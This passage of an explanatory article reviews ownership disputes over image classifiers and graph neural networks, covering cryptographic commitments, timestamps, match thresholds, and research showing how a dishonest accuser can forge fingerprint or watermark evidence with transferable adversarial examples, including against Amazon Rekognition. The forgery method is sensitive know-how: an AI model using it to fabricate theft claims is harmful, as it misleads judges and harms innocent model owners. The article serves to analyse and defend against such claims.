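The accuser must have committed to this evidence beforehand. A cryptographic commitment is a short code computed from some files, here the source model, the inputs, the labels and the accuser's identity. The code doesn't reveal the files, but anyone who later receives them can check that they match it. Changing even one pixel would break the match. The accuser posts the code on a public board that records the date. The suspect can register a model in the same way to prove that it existed by a certain date.

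The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

- The source model gives the claimed labels on a large enough share of the inputs.
- The suspect model does too.
- The commitment fits the model and the evidence that the accuser has handed over.
- The accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

Most of the schemes count a label as a match only if it is wrong for that input. Otherwise an accuser could submit ordinary photographs that every good classifier labels correctly.

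### Evidence that matches almost any model

These checks show that the two models share some unusual answers and that the accuser recorded those answers first, but not that other models would answer differently. An honest owner makes sure they would when making the fingerprint, but the judge never sees this step. A false claim against an independent model can therefore pass all four checks if the inputs are adversarial examples that fool most models for the task.

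In the toy example with three lines, the point (8, 6) is such an input because all three models label it "cat". A dishonest owner could commit to a hundred points like it instead of discarding them as an honest owner would, wait for a competitor to train a model, and then show the judge a perfect match.

Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples from transferring between models, which is an unsolved problem. They assume the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer, but they did not test that case.

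An accuser can falsely claim a model that is much more accurate than their own. On CIFAR-10, an accuser with a 75.0% accurate model could claim one that was 86.3% accurate. Making the false evidence took less than 20 minutes for each image dataset, not counting the time to train a few extra models. The effort required therefore won't deter false claims, at least for small classifiers.

### What the timestamp prevents

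A timestamp prevents forgery after the fact, in which someone studies a finished model and constructs evidence to fit it. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a watermark hidden in a network's internal states. None of 30,000 random keys passed the paper's test on its largest model, but a claimant who could inspect a model first was able to choose a key that passed. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes the same problem for dataset watermarks, where, without timestamps, the real owner can't prove whose evidence came first.

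If the suspect has registered the model, a forger's commitment will have a later date and fail the fourth check. But the false claims that Liu and colleagues study exploit weaknesses that most models for the task share, and the accuser can find these before the suspect model exists. The accuser's timestamp is then earlier than the suspect's, which makes the false claim look more credible.

Many innocent companies would lack even the protection against forgery. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp, and without one, a company can't use the fourth check to show that its model predates the evidence. The accuser could then fit the evidence to that one model, and the evidence would look like a good fingerprint because other independent models would not match it.

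### Whom the threshold favours

Liu and colleagues tried the three kinds of threshold described at the beginning. The threshold for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 was 28% when set from independent models, 87% when set from known stolen models, and 57.5% when set from both (the mixed threshold).

The lowest threshold favours accusers, including dishonest ones, while the highest favours suspects, including thieves. In these experiments, the mixed threshold is the midpoint between the other two.

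Liu and colleagues call the highest threshold "extracted", but they based it on stolen models made by fine-tuning the source model's own weights on its answers. Those models are not surrogates in the sense used here. A surrogate trained from scratch would probably match less often, so a judge who used this threshold would miss many surrogates. A threshold based on real surrogates would be lower, which would make false claims even easier.

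Liu and colleagues also want the judge to fix one threshold for all claims before receiving any. The judge therefore has to train a source model and make evidence for it by following the scheme's rules. The resulting threshold reflects how innocent models respond to honest evidence, which may differ from how they respond to the evidence in a particular dispute, and people making false claims exploit this difference.

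### Tests on six schemes

Liu and colleagues surveyed 11 watermarks and five fingerprints and found that all 16 schemes fit this description of a dispute. The fingerprints include IPGuard, conferrable examples and dataset inference. The survey leaves out watermarks that owners read directly from a model's weights, because earlier work had shown that thieves can easily remove them.

They tested six of the 16, though their introduction counts five, leaving out the blind watermark. The first watermark uses unrelated images with random wrong labels. The second, EWE, ties the watermark to features the model needs for its ordinary task. The blind watermark uses marked images that look like ordinary ones. DAWN gives customers a few deliberately wrong answers, which a surrogate then learns.

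The table shows the hardest case for the accuser, in which the two models have different architectures and separate training data. "ImageNet" here means ten randomly chosen classes from that dataset. The figures are matching rates in percent, except those for dataset inference, which are effect sizes rescaled to percentages.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim | ImageNet: mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim |
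|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 87.6 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.5 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 62.6 | 100.0 |

Every false claim exceeded the mixed threshold. Liu and colleagues write that false claims also exceeded the extracted threshold for all schemes except the blind watermark, but on CIFAR-10 the claim against DAWN reached only 69.3%, below the threshold of 76.0%. False claims were generally easier when the two models shared an architecture or training data. In those cases, the matching rate for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 rose to 98% or 99%.

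Some of the six rows repeat the same result. Three schemes have the same false-claim figures because the same kind of altered image worked against all of them. EWE and DAWN share another set of figures because both require the accuser to make models give a particular wrong label. This is usually harder than making them give any wrong label, but the claims still succeeded.

The conferrable examples method is designed to avoid inputs that fool independent models, and no independent model matched on more than 28% of the inputs when the evidence was honest. However, an independent model matched on 94.3% of the inputs in false evidence. The protection depends entirely on how the owner searches for inputs, which a judge who receives only the finished inputs can't check.

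Dataset inference was already unreliable with honest evidence. On CIFAR-10, independent models had effect sizes of up to 90%, higher than a stolen model's 72.8%. These are the accidental matches from similar data described earlier, which *Holmes* (2025) also found in fine-tuned models. Manipulated evidence raised the 90% to 100%, which adds little to the existing problem. A test on a commercial service gives better evidence of deliberate manipulation.

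### Amazon's Rekognition service

Rekognition is an Amazon service that detects features of faces in uploaded pictures. Liu and colleagues knew neither its architecture nor its training data. They trained their own classifier on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, and used it to claim ownership of Amazon's model.

When the accuser's evidence was honest, dataset inference gave Rekognition an effect size of 0.0, showing no sign that Amazon had trained on CelebA. Manipulating the evidence was enough to raise the effect size to 99.9%, which made theft appear certain.

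For the other five schemes, Rekognition matched on about 68% of the inputs. The highest threshold for any of them was 59%, so these claims also succeeded. But the classifiers had only two labels, so every mistake Rekognition made counted as a match, and the 68% means that it mislabelled about two thirds of the altered portraits. With more classes, a mistake would have counted as a match only if the accuser's model had made the same one.

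One of the successes, on CelebA, means little because the EWE watermark couldn't identify stolen models there. A stolen model matched on 2.0% of the watermark's images, while an independent model matched on 3.7%.

### A judge who makes or checks the evidence

False claims are possible because the accuser makes the evidence, so one remedy is to have the judge make it instead. The owner registers only the source model beforehand, and the judge makes a fingerprint from it if a dispute arises. Few owners will ever need a fingerprint, so this avoids unnecessary work. However, the judge would have to run the search that produces the fingerprint, which for conferrable examples includes training dozens of extra models.

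The judge has to be involved much earlier with watermarks, because the owner must add them before releasing the model. In *GENIE* (2024), a watermark for graph neural networks, the judge supplies the secret inputs and posts a timestamped code for them. Owners then have to deal with the judge for every model they protect, even if no dispute follows.

Dataset inference can't be fixed this way because its evidence depends on the owner's private training data, which a dishonest owner can manipulate before the judge sees it.

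The judge could instead ask for a mathematical proof that the accuser made the fingerprint correctly. Such proofs exist for ordinary computations, but this one would also have to cover the training of the source model, since the accuser could otherwise manipulate the model. Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation.

A more practical check is for the judge to train independent models and test the accuser's evidence on them. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the claim if the evidence flags all of them. That rule seems too lenient. If false evidence flags 90% of innocent models and the judge has ten, the chance that it flags all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the judge would let the false evidence through about two times in three.

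Rejecting a claim if its fingerprint flags any of the judge's ten models would be too strict. An honest fingerprint that flags 5% of innocent models would fail this test 40% of the time. If the judge rejects a claim only when its fingerprint flags at least three of the ten, the honest fingerprint fails about 1% of the time and the false evidence almost always fails. These figures assume that the judge's models are a random sample of innocent ones.

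The judge must also deny the accuser access to the independent models. An accuser who made many claims could query these models repeatedly and might find evidence that matches the suspect model but not the independent ones. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. In their experiments, an independent model took between 11 and 67.5 minutes to train, so training ten would be practical. If one model takes a month to train, training ten would take ten months on the same hardware.

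An innocent company could also protect its model with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is below the mixed threshold for conferrable examples but above the independent one. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues say such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. An accuser might overcome the defence with larger changes to the images, but a judge would be more likely to notice them.

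### FIT-Print: fixing the target in advance

*FIT-Print*, first released in January 2025, is designed to limit what an accuser can use as evidence. In most fingerprints, the expected answers are whatever the source model gives, so an accuser can search all possible inputs for ones on which models agree. FIT-Print instead requires the suspect's outputs to produce a particular pattern. The owner registers this pattern, along with the source model and the inputs, before any dispute.

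The pattern in the main experiments is a 16-by-16 black-and-white picture of a file and a pen, which gives 256 bits. One version of the method, FIT-ModelDiff, gets each bit by comparing the model's outputs for an image and a slightly altered version of it. The bit is 1 if the outputs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and 0 otherwise. The owner adjusts the alterations until the source model and some modified copies of it produce the picture. The other version, FIT-LIME, gets the bits by hiding parts of an image and measuring how this affects the model's uncertainty.

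A suspect model counts as stolen if at most 80 of its 256 bits are wrong. If each bit of an independent model were decided by a fair coin toss, about 128 would be wrong, and the chance of 80 or fewer would be just under one in a billion.

The paper also shows that comparing outputs without a target risks false accusations. ModelDiff, ZestOfLIME and SAC do not require shared mistakes, so an accuser can make an independent model look stolen by using very easy images, on which all good models give nearly the same confident answer. The table gives average distances from the source on photographs of dogs, and a smaller distance looks more like theft.

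| Method | Independent models, honest images | Independent models, easy images | Stolen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ZestOfLIME | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| SAC | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |

The easy images clearly made independent models look stolen only with ModelDiff. With ZestOfLIME, independent models moved closer to the source but remained further away than the average stolen model. SAC could barely separate independent models from stolen ones even with honestly chosen images.

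In FIT-Print's own evaluation, neither of its two versions flagged any independent models in 144 tests, while IPGuard flagged 30.6%. Both versions also recognised all 48 stolen models, including eight surrogates and 12 copies adapted to new tasks. The worst of these had 22.7% of its bits wrong, below the limit of 31.6%.

The tests also included an accuser who tried to make the pattern appear in independent models by using other independent models in the search. This hardly changed the error rates, which stayed above the limit, probably because many models may share a weakness, but it is much harder to make them all produce the same 256 chosen bits.

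### What FIT-Print still assumes

The 144 tests are weaker evidence than they seem. FIT-Print compared each of four source models with the 36 stolen versions of the other three, so each of the 48 stolen models was used three times. For each source, only a third of the 36 came from a model trained on the same images, and no two sources shared both architecture and training data. The tests therefore provide little evidence about independent models that share both, which are the ones an owner is most likely to mistake for copies.

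The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the assumption that each bit of an independent model is wrong with probability 50%, independently of the others, like a coin toss. FIT-Print's results contradict this assumption when the suspect returns only labels. With FIT-ModelDiff, independent models had an average of 36.9% of their bits wrong in that setting. If each bit were wrong with that probability, still independently, an independent model would fall within the limit about 3.5% of the time. No independent model did so in the tests, but on average they were only about 14 bits above the limit. FIT-Print reports no test of a dishonest accuser with labels alone.

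The accuser also chooses the target. If innocent models tend to give a certain bit on a certain input, a dishonest accuser can include that bit in the target, making a false match more likely than calculated. The verifier could prevent this by assigning a random pattern as the target. This shouldn't make theft harder for the owner to detect, since FIT-Print separated stolen from independent models just as well with random noise as with a logo.

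FIT-Print's abstract says the method "perfectly neutralizes" false claims, but its discussion of limitations acknowledges there is no formal proof of this. The method also needs a trusted institution to register models and fingerprints, and none exists yet. The paper suggests that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could do this.

### Before a match can count as evidence

*Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) proposes a procedure for disputes over watermarks in graph neural networks. Before releasing a model, the owner commits to the secret inputs, the expected answers, the threshold and the method used to set it. In a dispute, an independent auditor checks the commitment and runs the test exactly as registered. The owner may not adjust the threshold, search for better evidence or leave out tests that failed. Most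 of this procedure would suit fingerprints too.

An accuser has to disclose every fingerprint it has registered, because registering many is easy and makes a false match more likely. Suppose an accuser registers 100 fingerprints, each with a 1% chance of matching a given innocent model. If these chances are independent, at least one fingerprint will match 63% of the time. An auditor who sees only the matching fingerprint would think a false match unlikely.

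This procedure would not by itself stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues describe, because an accuser can commit to bad evidence and then follow every rule. The auditor also has to either make the fingerprint or test it on independent models that the accuser could never query. Some of those models should have the suspect's architecture and similar training data.

Li and Shen would treat a match as support for an ownership claim, but not as proof. They would also have the auditor consider training records, licences, signed code and release dates, and they treat the result as inconclusive if this evidence conflicts with the test or if both sides pass it. A company that trains its own models therefore has good reason to register each one before release and keep the training records. Registration would defeat evidence created afterwards, and the records could help rebut an accuser whose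 evidence is older than the model.
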